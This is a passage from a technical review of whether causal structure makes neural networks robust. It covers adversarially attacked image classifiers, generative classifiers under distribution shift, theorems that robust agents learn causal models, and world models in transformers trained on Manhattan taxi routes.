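| Data set | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.45 |
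|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 27.2 / 64.3 | 10.5 / 53.2 | 10.3 / 38.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | 31.0 / 62.0 | 26.0 / 51.0 | 20.0 / 38.0 |
| DomainNet (objects) | 33.0 / 63.0 | 28.0 / 43.0 | 27.0 / 23.0 |

GLEAN is already 30 to 37 points ahead at radius 0, where the attacker can't change anything, so most of its advantage comes from handling the shift, which the other methods weren't designed to do. On CelebA, GLEAN keeps 82% of its accuracy when the radius increases from 0 to 0.25, and the simplest smoothing method keeps 84%.

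Qiao and colleagues also tested GLEAN with parts removed. On Colored MNIST, certified accuracy fell clearly without the IRM penalty but only slightly without the constraint on the encoder. That constraint is still necessary because without it the guarantee no longer extends to pixels.

The guarantee across domains is only that two images from different domains get the same answer if the encoder gives them the same features. It doesn't ensure that the encoder will find the right features in a new domain, and IRM can fail at this.

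### Does separating the signals make a classifier robust?

Ness and colleagues tested whether classifiers that separate the causal and confounding signals more completely are harder to attack. They compared four designs:

- CAMA, a generative model, uses separate encoders for different causes of the image.
- CaaM uses an attention mechanism to select the causal features and treats the rest as confounding.
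- CausalAdv uses the two orthogonal layers described above.
- DICE masks the pixels that most affect a reference classifier's loss and uses what is left as the confounding signal.

They trained each design on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). CAMA kept its own architecture, and the other three used ResNet-18. They attacked the resulting twelve models in seven ways, four of which were versions of PGD. None of the attacks was designed for a particular model.

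They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the two signals. Distance correlation is 0 only if two signals are independent, so a separation of 1 means full independence. The table shows clean accuracy, then average accuracy under attack, both in per cent, with separation in brackets.

| Design | Adversarial training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | No | 95.6 → 81.8 (0.92) | 35.1 → 23.3 (0.93) | 15.2 → 9.2 (0.91) |
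| CaaM | No | 99.6 → 18.3 (0.02) | 83.6 → 4.5 (0.06) | 54.7 → 1.7 (0.32) |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 99.3 → 97.4 (0.72) | 80.5 → 45.4 (0.85) | 52.4 → 23.7 (0.90) |
| DICE | Yes | 99.1 → 97.0 (0.74) | 79.3 → 39.7 (0.33) | 52.1 → 22.3 (0.20) |

Models with greater separation lost less accuracy under attack (r = −0.82 between separation and accuracy loss, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that causal disentanglement helps. But separation was not significantly correlated with the models' accuracy under attack (r = 0.43).

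The difference between these two results is partly due to CAMA. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls by only 6 points, the smallest drop of the four, but it starts at 15.2% and can't fall much further. A small drop doesn't by itself show robustness, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have no drop. CausalAdv loses 29 points and still classifies more than twice as many attacked images correctly as CAMA.

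CaaM accounts for much of the remaining correlation. It has the lowest average separation and by far the largest drops, but it was designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings and had no adversarial training. Without its three models, the correlation between separation and the drop weakens from −0.82 to −0.48, which is not significant for nine models (p ≈ 0.2). The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack falls from 0.43 to 0.10.

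The fairest comparison in the data is between CausalAdv and DICE, which share an architecture and were both trained on PGD attacks. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv's separation is 0.90 and DICE's is 0.20, but their accuracies under attack differ by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies differ by 5.7 points. Ness and colleagues tracked DICE during training on CIFAR-100 and found that, after a certain point, separation increased while accuracy under attack fell. They suggest overfitting may be the reason.

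The twelve models are four designs tested three times each, so the p-value of 0.001 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The study also had no non-causal control, such as an ordinary ResNet-18 with and without adversarial training, so it didn't measure how much robustness the causal designs added. Ness and colleagues caution that four designs and three fairly simple data sets don't allow definite conclusions.

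### Larger gains without causal design

Other additions to adversarial training improve robustness by similar amounts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a 4.99% gain in its combined score over several attacks for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CAFE gained 3.2 points under AutoAttack when Kim and colleagues added it to Mądry's method on the same type of network. The scores aren't directly comparable, but they give no indication that CAFE's causal approach is unusually effective.

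Scale makes a much bigger difference. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness increased with network size and the amount of synthetic training data. Robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, whose entries end in 2024, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* lists it as adversarially trained and mentions no causal component. CausalAdv's best result under the same attack limit was 54.1%, and CAFE's was 51.3%. (A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives the maximum robust accuracy as 64%, which seems to be an error.)

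The leading model is a much larger network, WideResNet-94-16, so the difference of more than 20 points doesn't mean that causal additions are useless. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a network larger than WideResNet-34-10, so their results don't show whether a causal addition would still improve a network as robust as the leading model.

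## Generative models with and without causal structure

Most of the classifiers in the previous section predict the label from the image. A generative classifier instead models how each class produces images, which is the causal direction if the class causes the image. Some generative classifiers are very hard to attack, but others have no robustness, so modeling the causal direction isn't enough to make a classifier robust.

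### Classifying an image by explaining it

A generative classifier uses Bayes' rule to combine how likely an image $x$ is given each class $y$, written $p(x \mid y)$, with how common the class is.

Suppose people produce a particular scrawl three times as often when writing a 7 as when writing a 1. If both digits are equally common, the scrawl is a 7 with probability 75%. If 1s become nine times as common as 7s, the probability falls to 3/(3 + 9) = 25%. A generative classifier needs only the new digit frequencies to calculate this, because people still write each digit the same way.

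Other shifts change $p(x \mid y)$ itself, such as when cows start appearing on beaches. A perfect generative classifier and a perfect ordinary one also give the same probabilities for images like those in training, since Bayes' rule turns one into the other. Any further advantage of the generative classifier must come from how the models learn from limited data, or from extra causal structure inside $p(x \mid y)$.

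*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes two ways to build a generative classifier. The image classifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the test image, predicts that noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class with the lowest error. The text classifier uses a language model that reads a class marker before the text, and it chooses the class whose marker makes the text most probable. Both methods have to test every class separately, and Li and colleagues say these classifiers, especially diffusion models, currently take too much computation to be practical.

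### Robustness on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence that generative classifiers can resist attacks, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) write that the 2018 classifier had the best robust accuracy on MNIST at the time and proves that such models can be very robust in practice. But it was very slow, and its designers showed it working only on MNIST.

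*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) introduced CAMA, a model with more causal structure. CAMA treats an image as the effect of its class $Y$, manipulations $M$ such as shifting or rotating the digit, and all other causes $Z$, such as handwriting style.

$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x \mid y,z,m)$$

CAMA models an attack as an intervention on $M$, which leaves the mechanism that produces the image intact. During training on clean images, $M$ is fixed at zero. At test time, CAMA estimates $M$ from the image and uses that estimate when comparing the classes. It can also be fine-tuned on unlabeled altered images by updating only the parts that deal with $M$.

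After training on clean digits, CAMA was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on vertically shifted ones. Fine-tuning on 1% of the shifted test images made it clearly more accurate. As the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts, a model with a separate part for the altered mechanism was easy to fix.

CAMA was also much more robust than an ordinary network to one-step and PGD attacks on MNIST, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. But Zhang, Zhang and Li fine-tuned on all the attacked test images and then measured accuracy on those same images. An adaptive attacker would calculate a new attack against the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Zhang and Li also acknowledge that their causal definition of a manipulation excludes gradient-based attacks, because these depend on the label and the model under attack.

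Natural images were harder for fully generative classifiers of this type, which got fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so Zhang, Zhang and Li used only the airplane and frog images. CAMA's clean accuracy on these was 88.9%, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network. CAMA was more robust under attack, and fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points.

Their experiment on synthetic measurements comes closer to isolating the effect of causal structure. They knew the true causal graph and gave some versions of CAMA a wrong one, in which they swapped effects of the target with other causes of those effects. CAMA did about as well with one pair swapped as with the correct graph, but it became much less robust as they swapped more pairs. Since the versions differed mainly in their graphs, this is good evidence that the correct structure helped, at least on data generated from a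 known graph.

### Why the results didn't carry over to CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues built generative classifiers that also reject any image that is too improbable, so an attacker has to produce an image that is misclassified but not rejected. One of their attacks starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the image being attacked, avoiding rejection on the way. This attack never succeeded on MNIST, where the permitted change had a Euclidean length of up to 1.5, but always succeeded on CIFAR-10, where the limit was only 0.13.

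To find the reason, they blended pairs of images from different classes. A blend of a 3 and a 7 isn't a digit, and the MNIST model usually rejected such images. It accepted every blend between the two originals for only 0.5% of pairs. The CIFAR-10 model accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs and, on average, assigned the blends a slightly higher probability than real images. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without the model rejecting any image along the way.

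Fetaya and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the training images. With ten classes, knowing the label can save at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits when describing an image. Their CIFAR-10 models needed about 3.5 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or roughly 10,800 bits per image, so getting the class right could improve the objective only slightly. A model trained in the usual way classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changes that gave more weight to the label raised this to 84.0%.

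To test this explanation, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs. Their model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it now assigned high probability to blends, as it had on CIFAR-10. The digit caused the same shape as before, so the difference came from the amount of detail unrelated to the class.

They also prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can be easy to attack. Consider two classes of points in 200 dimensions:

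- 99% of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, and the other 1% lies inside the ball of radius 1.
- Class B lies between radius 2 and radius 3, except for one point in a million, which lies inside the ball.

Suppose a model has learned class B perfectly but spreads class A evenly over the ball and the shell. This is nearly correct, because in 200 dimensions the ball contains only about five billionths of their combined volume. But the model then assigns almost none of class A's probability to the ball and labels everything there B, although A is 10,000 times as common there. An attacker can move almost any class A point inwards by at most 0.1 and get the wrong label. The model can't detect the attack either, because it assigns the new point a higher probability than the old one.

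### CausalDiff

Five years later, the most robust classifiers of this kind use diffusion models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, combine one with the separation of causal and other features that the previous section described. Their model generates an image from two codes. $S$ contains the features that determine the label, and $Z$ contains the rest, such as fur colour and background. Training rewards the model for reproducing the image from both codes, for predicting the label from $S$, and for keeping the information in $S$ and $Z$ separate. It classifies an image in three steps:

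1. Adjust the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model, which should remove an attacker's changes. This is called purification.
2. Search for the values of $S$ and $Z$ that best reproduce the purified image.
3. Predict the label from $S$ alone.

The second step is a practical version of the search through causes that Kilbertus and colleagues imagined. It starts from an encoder's estimate, so an attacker may still mislead it. CausalDiff treats the label as an effect of $S$ and doesn't use Bayes' rule, so it isn't strictly a generative classifier.

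Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack under two limits, 8/255 per pixel and a Euclidean length of 0.5, and with StAdv, which distorts an image by moving its pixels. The attacker could compute gradients through all three steps. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Classifier | Clean | AutoAttack, per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (per-pixel attacks) | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
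| SBGC, generative | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CAMA | 32.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| RDC, generative with purification | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
| CausalDiff | 90.2 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.2 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 91.2 |
| Its purification with an ordinary classifier | 83.2 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 82.2 |

SBGC is the clearest evidence that the causal direction doesn't provide robustness by itself. This generative classifier had the highest clean accuracy in the table, but every attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training worked well against the kind of attack used in training but failed against StAdv. CausalDiff did well against all three attacks without being trained on any of them. Under BPDA+EOT, an attack designed for defences with random steps or unusable gradients, CausalDiff reached 88.5%, while the best earlier purification method in that comparison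 reached 81.4%.

The last two rows suggest that purification and the search for causal features both contribute. RDC is the best non-causal comparison, and CausalDiff beats it by 7.3 points under the per-pixel limit even though RDC uses a stronger type of diffusion model. The result is less clear on CIFAR-100, where CausalDiff's robust accuracy is 3 points higher than RDC's but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. On synthetic data, separating $S$ from $Z$ raised accuracy under the largest attack from 61.4% to 71.8%, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues generated those data from the causal structure that the model assumes.

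CausalDiff's 83.0% is higher than the 75.3% of the most robust adversarially trained network in the previous section, but the figure is uncertain. It comes from a random sample of 512 images, so its margin of error is about 3 points. Without purification, accuracy under StAdv was the same as clean accuracy, either because the model may be immune to this attack or because the gradients may have been no use to the attacker. In CausalDiff's comparison with other methods, two versions of CausalAdv scored 8.8% and 24.4% under the per-pixel limit, far below the 54.1% that its designers reported, so some of those methods may be stronger than they appear here. Testing CausalDiff with an independent adaptive attack would give better evidence than any of these comparisons.

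### Generative classifiers under distribution shift

Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones on five data sets. They trained every model from scratch and used only in-distribution accuracy to choose settings. Each cell in the table gives in-distribution accuracy followed by accuracy under the shift, in per cent. For every data set except Camelyon17, the second figure is the accuracy on the model's worst group. The last column compares the generative models with the line that relates the two accuracies for ordinary models.

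| Data set | ERM | Generative | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 96.8 → 79.4 | On it |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 → 27.5 | 62.8 → 35.8 | On it |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 | Possibly above |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 → 50.5 | 91.2 → 69.4 | Above |
| CivilComments | 90.6 → 53.3 | 79.8 → 61.4 | Above |

The generative classifier did better under all five shifts, but on Waterbirds and FMoW its gain is no larger than expected from its higher in-distribution accuracy. The evidence for effective robustness comes mainly from CelebA and CivilComments. On CelebA, blond men are rare in the training data, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 19 points above ERM's, at nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. But a simpler method, which trains an ordinary network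 on equal numbers from each class, reached 68.9% worst-group accuracy and 94.1% in-distribution accuracy. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8 points in worst-group accuracy but lost 11 points in in-distribution accuracy.

The generative image models were also larger, with 395 million parameters compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary network. Using larger ordinary networks didn't help, but even those were much smaller than the generative models. The comparison on CivilComments is fairer, because Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters as the generative one. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. Training the ordinary classifier to predict the text as well as the label barely changed this (35.4%), so the benefit came from modelling the text given the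 label.

They explain this by what each model still has to learn once it has found a shortcut. If a spurious feature already gives the right answer for most training examples, training on them does little to make an ordinary classifier learn anything else, whereas a generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input. In their measurements, the training signal from these examples soon almost vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

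This doesn't mean that generative classifiers prefer causes. Li and colleagues studied a simple case with labels of +1 and −1, a core feature that equals the label plus noise, and a spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time. They used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a normal distribution to each class and gives each feature a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\text{difference between class means}}{\text{variance within a class}}$$

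if the features are independent within each class. Suppose that the spurious feature also takes the values +1 and −1 and that training data are unlimited. Its weight is then $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$.

| Noise in the core feature (standard deviation) | Weight of the core feature | Accuracy when the spurious feature is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 63% |

The classifier almost ignores the spurious feature when there is little noise, but relies on both features nearly equally when there is more. In the paper's experiments with finite data, the generative method also did worse than an ordinary classifier, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, when the noise was 0.6. The generative method relies more on features that vary little within a class, whether or not they are causal, so it helps with spurious correlations only if the causal feature varies less than the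 spurious one.

Evidence from ImageNet is also mixed. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested generative classifiers on five shifted versions of the data set. The generative classifiers did better than ResNets on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers often misclassify. On the other four versions, the VAR classifier had no noticeable advantage, but a diffusion classifier did better on sketches than all but one of the ordinary models.

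### When a causal layer amplifies disturbances

None of these comparisons pairs a generative model with a version that differs only in having a causal graph among its internal variables. A workshop paper, *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026), comes closer. It compares a variational autoencoder (VAE) with two causal counterparts: CausalVAE, which has linear causal equations, and SCM-VAE, which has non-linear ones. It also compares BiGAN, which uses a different method of training an image generator, with its causal counterpart, DEAR.

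Each model encoded and reconstructed original and perturbed images of a simulated pendulum and of faces from CelebA, a dataset of photographs. The perturbed images covered 16 perturbations at 5 levels of severity. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images differ by comparing image features extracted by a standard network. A lower FID means that the perturbation had less effect.

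On the pendulum images, the VAE and BiGAN were more robust to most perturbations than CausalVAE and DEAR. SCM-VAE was more robust than the VAE and CausalVAE. On CelebA, the causal models were more robust than the ordinary ones.

To explain the pendulum results, Benhamza and colleagues derive a bound. In CausalVAE, the encoder produces independent noise terms $\eta$, and a causal layer turns them into causal variables:

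$$z = P\eta, \qquad P = (I - A^\top)^{-1}$$

where $A$ contains the weights of the links in the causal graph. A disturbance in one variable also reaches its effects, so the layer can amplify it. The largest possible amplification is the largest singular value of $P$, written $\lambda_1(P)$. With two variables and no link between them, it is 1. With one link of weight 1,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1(P) = \frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.62$$

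For example, a disturbance of (0.85, 0.53), which has length 1, becomes (0.85, 1.38), which has length 1.62.

The overall amplification from $\eta$ to the reconstructed image is at most

$$k = a\,c\,\lambda_1(P)$$

where $a$ is the decoder's largest amplification and $c$ covers the other parts of the causal layer. An ordinary VAE has only the decoder, so $k = a$. If the encoder's noise has a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and its amplification is at most $b$, the reconstruction changes by no more than $r$, with probability above $q$, for any perturbation shorter than

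$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\,\frac{r^2}{k^2} - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

When the noise is negligible, this length is proportional to $1/k$. All else being equal, adding a single link of weight 1 therefore reduces the guaranteed length to 62% of its original value.

In a graph without cycles, the singular values of $P$ multiply to 1, so the largest is at least 1 and the linear step can't improve the guarantee. A causal model can have a better guarantee only if other parts of the network shrink disturbances enough to compensate. Benhamza and colleagues attribute SCM-VAE's good results to its non-linear function, which can shrink disturbances after the linear step.

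The causal graph alone doesn't explain their results. $\lambda_1(P)$ was 1.71 for both data sets, yet CausalVAE and DEAR did worse than the ordinary models on one and better on the other. Benhamza and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the other parts of the networks amplify disturbances. The bound is also only a guarantee, so a model with a worse bound can still be more robust in practice.

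The causal models may also have benefited from the labels used as additional supervision in training. The theory assumes that the encoder receives the same label for the original and the perturbed image. If the experiments also gave it the same label for both, the label could have stabilised the reconstructions even without a causal graph.

The experiments measured how much reconstructed images changed, rather than classification errors. A low FID means a model's reconstructions stayed much the same, but they could still be bad, since a model that returned the same picture for every input would get a perfect score.

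## What robust agents and sequence models have inside

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model some causal structure and then measured its robustness. Researchers have also asked whether a robust system must have learned the causes at work in its environment. Under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a very wide range of distribution shifts must have learned them. But a model of the environment doesn't guarantee robustness, since one closely studied network contains an accurate street map and still gets lost.

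### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. In classification, for example, the decision is the predicted label. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

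The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. It knows which intervention or mixture applies, but it can't retrain. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the utility.
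- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. If one policy were always best, the agent could follow it without learning anything.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions, anyone who knows the utility function can work out the causal graph and all its probabilities from those decisions. The graph includes every variable that influences the utility, even those the agent never observes. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

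### Reading the causal model off the agent's decisions

The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to issue a flood warning without seeing the rain or the river. A warning is worth 4 if the river floods and −1 if it doesn't, and silence is worth 0. We want to find $p$, the probability of a flood when someone forces heavy rain to fall.

1. Tell the agent that someone has forced heavy rain. Suppose it issues a warning.
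2. Find an intervention that leads to the opposite decision. If someone dams the river so that it can't flood, the agent stays silent.
3. Tell the agent that the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. A warning is now worth

$$q\,[4p - (1-p)] - (1-q) = 5pq - 1$$

4. Raise $q$ from 0 to 1 and note where the decision changes. An optimal agent switches when a warning is worth exactly 0, at $q = 1/(5p)$. If it switches at $q = 1/3$, then $p = 0.6$.

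The same method might give a flood probability of 0.1 when someone forces dry weather. Forcing the rain changes the flood probability, so rain is a cause of floods. If the flood probability is 0.25 when nobody interferes with the rain, heavy rain must occur 30% of the time, which completes the model.

An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.1 may switch slightly too early or too late. The estimate of $p$ could then be between about 0.55 and 0.67. If heavy rain only raised the probability of a flood from 0.58 to 0.60, this error would hide the causal link.

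Richens and Everitt also point out that when we can't infer the causal direction between features and labels from the data, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. If one could, then by the theorem we could infer that direction from its decisions.

### Agents that pursue many goals

The first assumption excludes most robots and game-playing agents, whose actions change their environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to such agents in 2025. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that face new goals instead of distribution shifts.

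Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. It receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

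$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n = 51$ and 0.05 when $n = 201$. An agent that handles long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if it often fails.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes one family of these goals, in which the agent's first action commits it to one of two outcomes. For example, it might choose between "the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 attempts" and "the door opens more than $k$ times". If the agent switches from the second option to the first when $k$ reaches about 70, its policy contains the information that the door opens about 70% of the time.

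An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes can choose the best next action without revealing any probabilities, so none can be recovered from it. For agents with longer goals, the method also worked in a simulation that violated the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained these agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average when average regret was low.

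This world model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what each action will do but generally can't show whether one part of the state causes another at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Nayebi extends the approach to agents that choose actions at random, see only part of the state, and have low regret on average instead of in the worst case.

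### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that robust agents have causal knowledge, but this doesn't imply that agents with causal knowledge are robust. Richens and Everitt do prove a converse of sorts, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any known shift. Like the worst-case theorem for causal predictors, this result describes what someone can do with the right causal information, and doesn't show that a network containing that information will use it. Richens and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, which proves that the policy contains a world model but not that the agent plans with it.

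The proofs of the two theorems use only the agent's inputs and decisions, so two networks that always make the same decisions yield the same causal model, however different they are inside. The theorems therefore don't imply that the causal model occupies separate modules. Nayebi claims that tasks divided into separate blocks favour "informational modularity", but this depends on the tasks, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

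The theorems provide even less information about adversarial examples. Richens and Everitt mention adversarial robustness as an example of a shift that interventions can represent, but they don't prove that a network with a causal model resists altered inputs. Their agent also knows which shift has occurred, while an attacker doesn't reveal how the input was changed.

The robustness condition is also demanding, because the agent must cope with local interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have learned a less complete model. Many of the classifiers in earlier sections failed under a single shift, so the theorem implies little about what they had learned.

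### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested what transformers learn about a world with known rules. They turned Manhattan taxi journeys into sequences, each with an origin, a destination, and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The transformers learned only to predict the next turn and never saw the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

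The models' best guess for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. But a high score on this test can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A model that gives every column the same probability encodes nothing about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

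They therefore added two tests, compression and distinction. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is coherent. Distinction tests whether the network can identify continuations that are possible after one route but not the other when the current intersections or destinations differ. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table compares networks trained on three kinds of route, with all results in per cent.

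| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with varying street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns forced | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns forced | 0 | 0 | 74 |

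The three networks were almost equally good at ordinary journeys, but only the one trained on random walks could handle frequent detours. It also did best on the coherence tests. This fits the idea that a better internal map makes a network more robust, but the networks differed in other ways. The random-walk network was trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network and had about 17 times as many parameters. Random walks also resemble detours more than shortest routes do, so the detours were a smaller shift from its training data.

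Even the random-walk network seemed to have a poor map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

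Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced moves, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle about three people but scored 21% on compression. The researchers didn't test whether its answers to the puzzles were less robust as a result.

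### An accurate map that the network misuses

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, a simple readout also correctly predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to.

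To check whether the network uses this information, they edited its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move away from its destination. The network then chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time. Inserting the activation pattern of a random intersection produced that move only 8% of the time. The network therefore had an accurate map and used it to choose turns.

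The network's errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores intersections in superposition, so their activation patterns overlap. When the taxi is on a long journey and still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and interference can make the network act as if the taxi were somewhere else. Such situations are very rare in training, but forced detours make them more common.

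Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. In a harsh version of the detour test, which usually forced the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, successful journeys rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. In a separate test without forced detours, the share of journeys with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These results are better evidence than a comparison of separately trained networks, because only the internal signal changed. But the experimenters supplied the correct position, so the method helps diagnose the fault but isn't a defence the network could use on its own.

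They also used the same methods to compare several networks. The last column shows results for the harsh detour test, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Intersections identified reliably | Street connections predicted | Successful journeys with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Shortest routes with varying street lengths | 17.1 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
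| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Random walks, narrower network that also predicts its next internal state | 99.9 | 94.8 | 78.5 |

The two networks with poor maps almost never completed a journey with detours. But among the three with good maps, the narrower networks did much better than the large one, even though one of them predicted street connections less accurately. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliably each network tracks the taxi's position. A good map may therefore be necessary for handling detours, but it isn't enough.

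The harsh detour test resembles an adversarial attack because it uses the network's own predictions to choose the worst turn. But each forced turn moves the taxi and so changes the correct next move, whereas the correct label of an attacked image stays the same.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa also contributed to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. The test is to give the trained model a small amount of data from a new task and see how it extrapolates. If the model has learned Newton's laws, its extrapolations should depend on the gravitational forces.

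The transformer predicted orbits accurately but showed no such tendency. When the researchers had it predict forces and searched for an equation that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It compares the result to Kepler's geometric description of orbits, which predicts where planets go without explaining why.

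This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem. A geometric description can be enough to predict orbits like those in the training data, but the theorem would also require good predictions after interventions, such as a change in the sun's mass. The 2025 study does connect internal structure to later performance, since models that did better on its test also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the same underlying laws. But this is a correlation across models, and it concerns adaptation to new tasks rather than resistance to attacks.

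### Training a network to follow a causal diagram

Researchers can explicitly train a network to have the right structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training, which turns the swap test for causal abstraction into a training objective. Suppose we want a network to add three numbers in two steps, first $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$.

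1. Choose a group of neurons to represent $S$.
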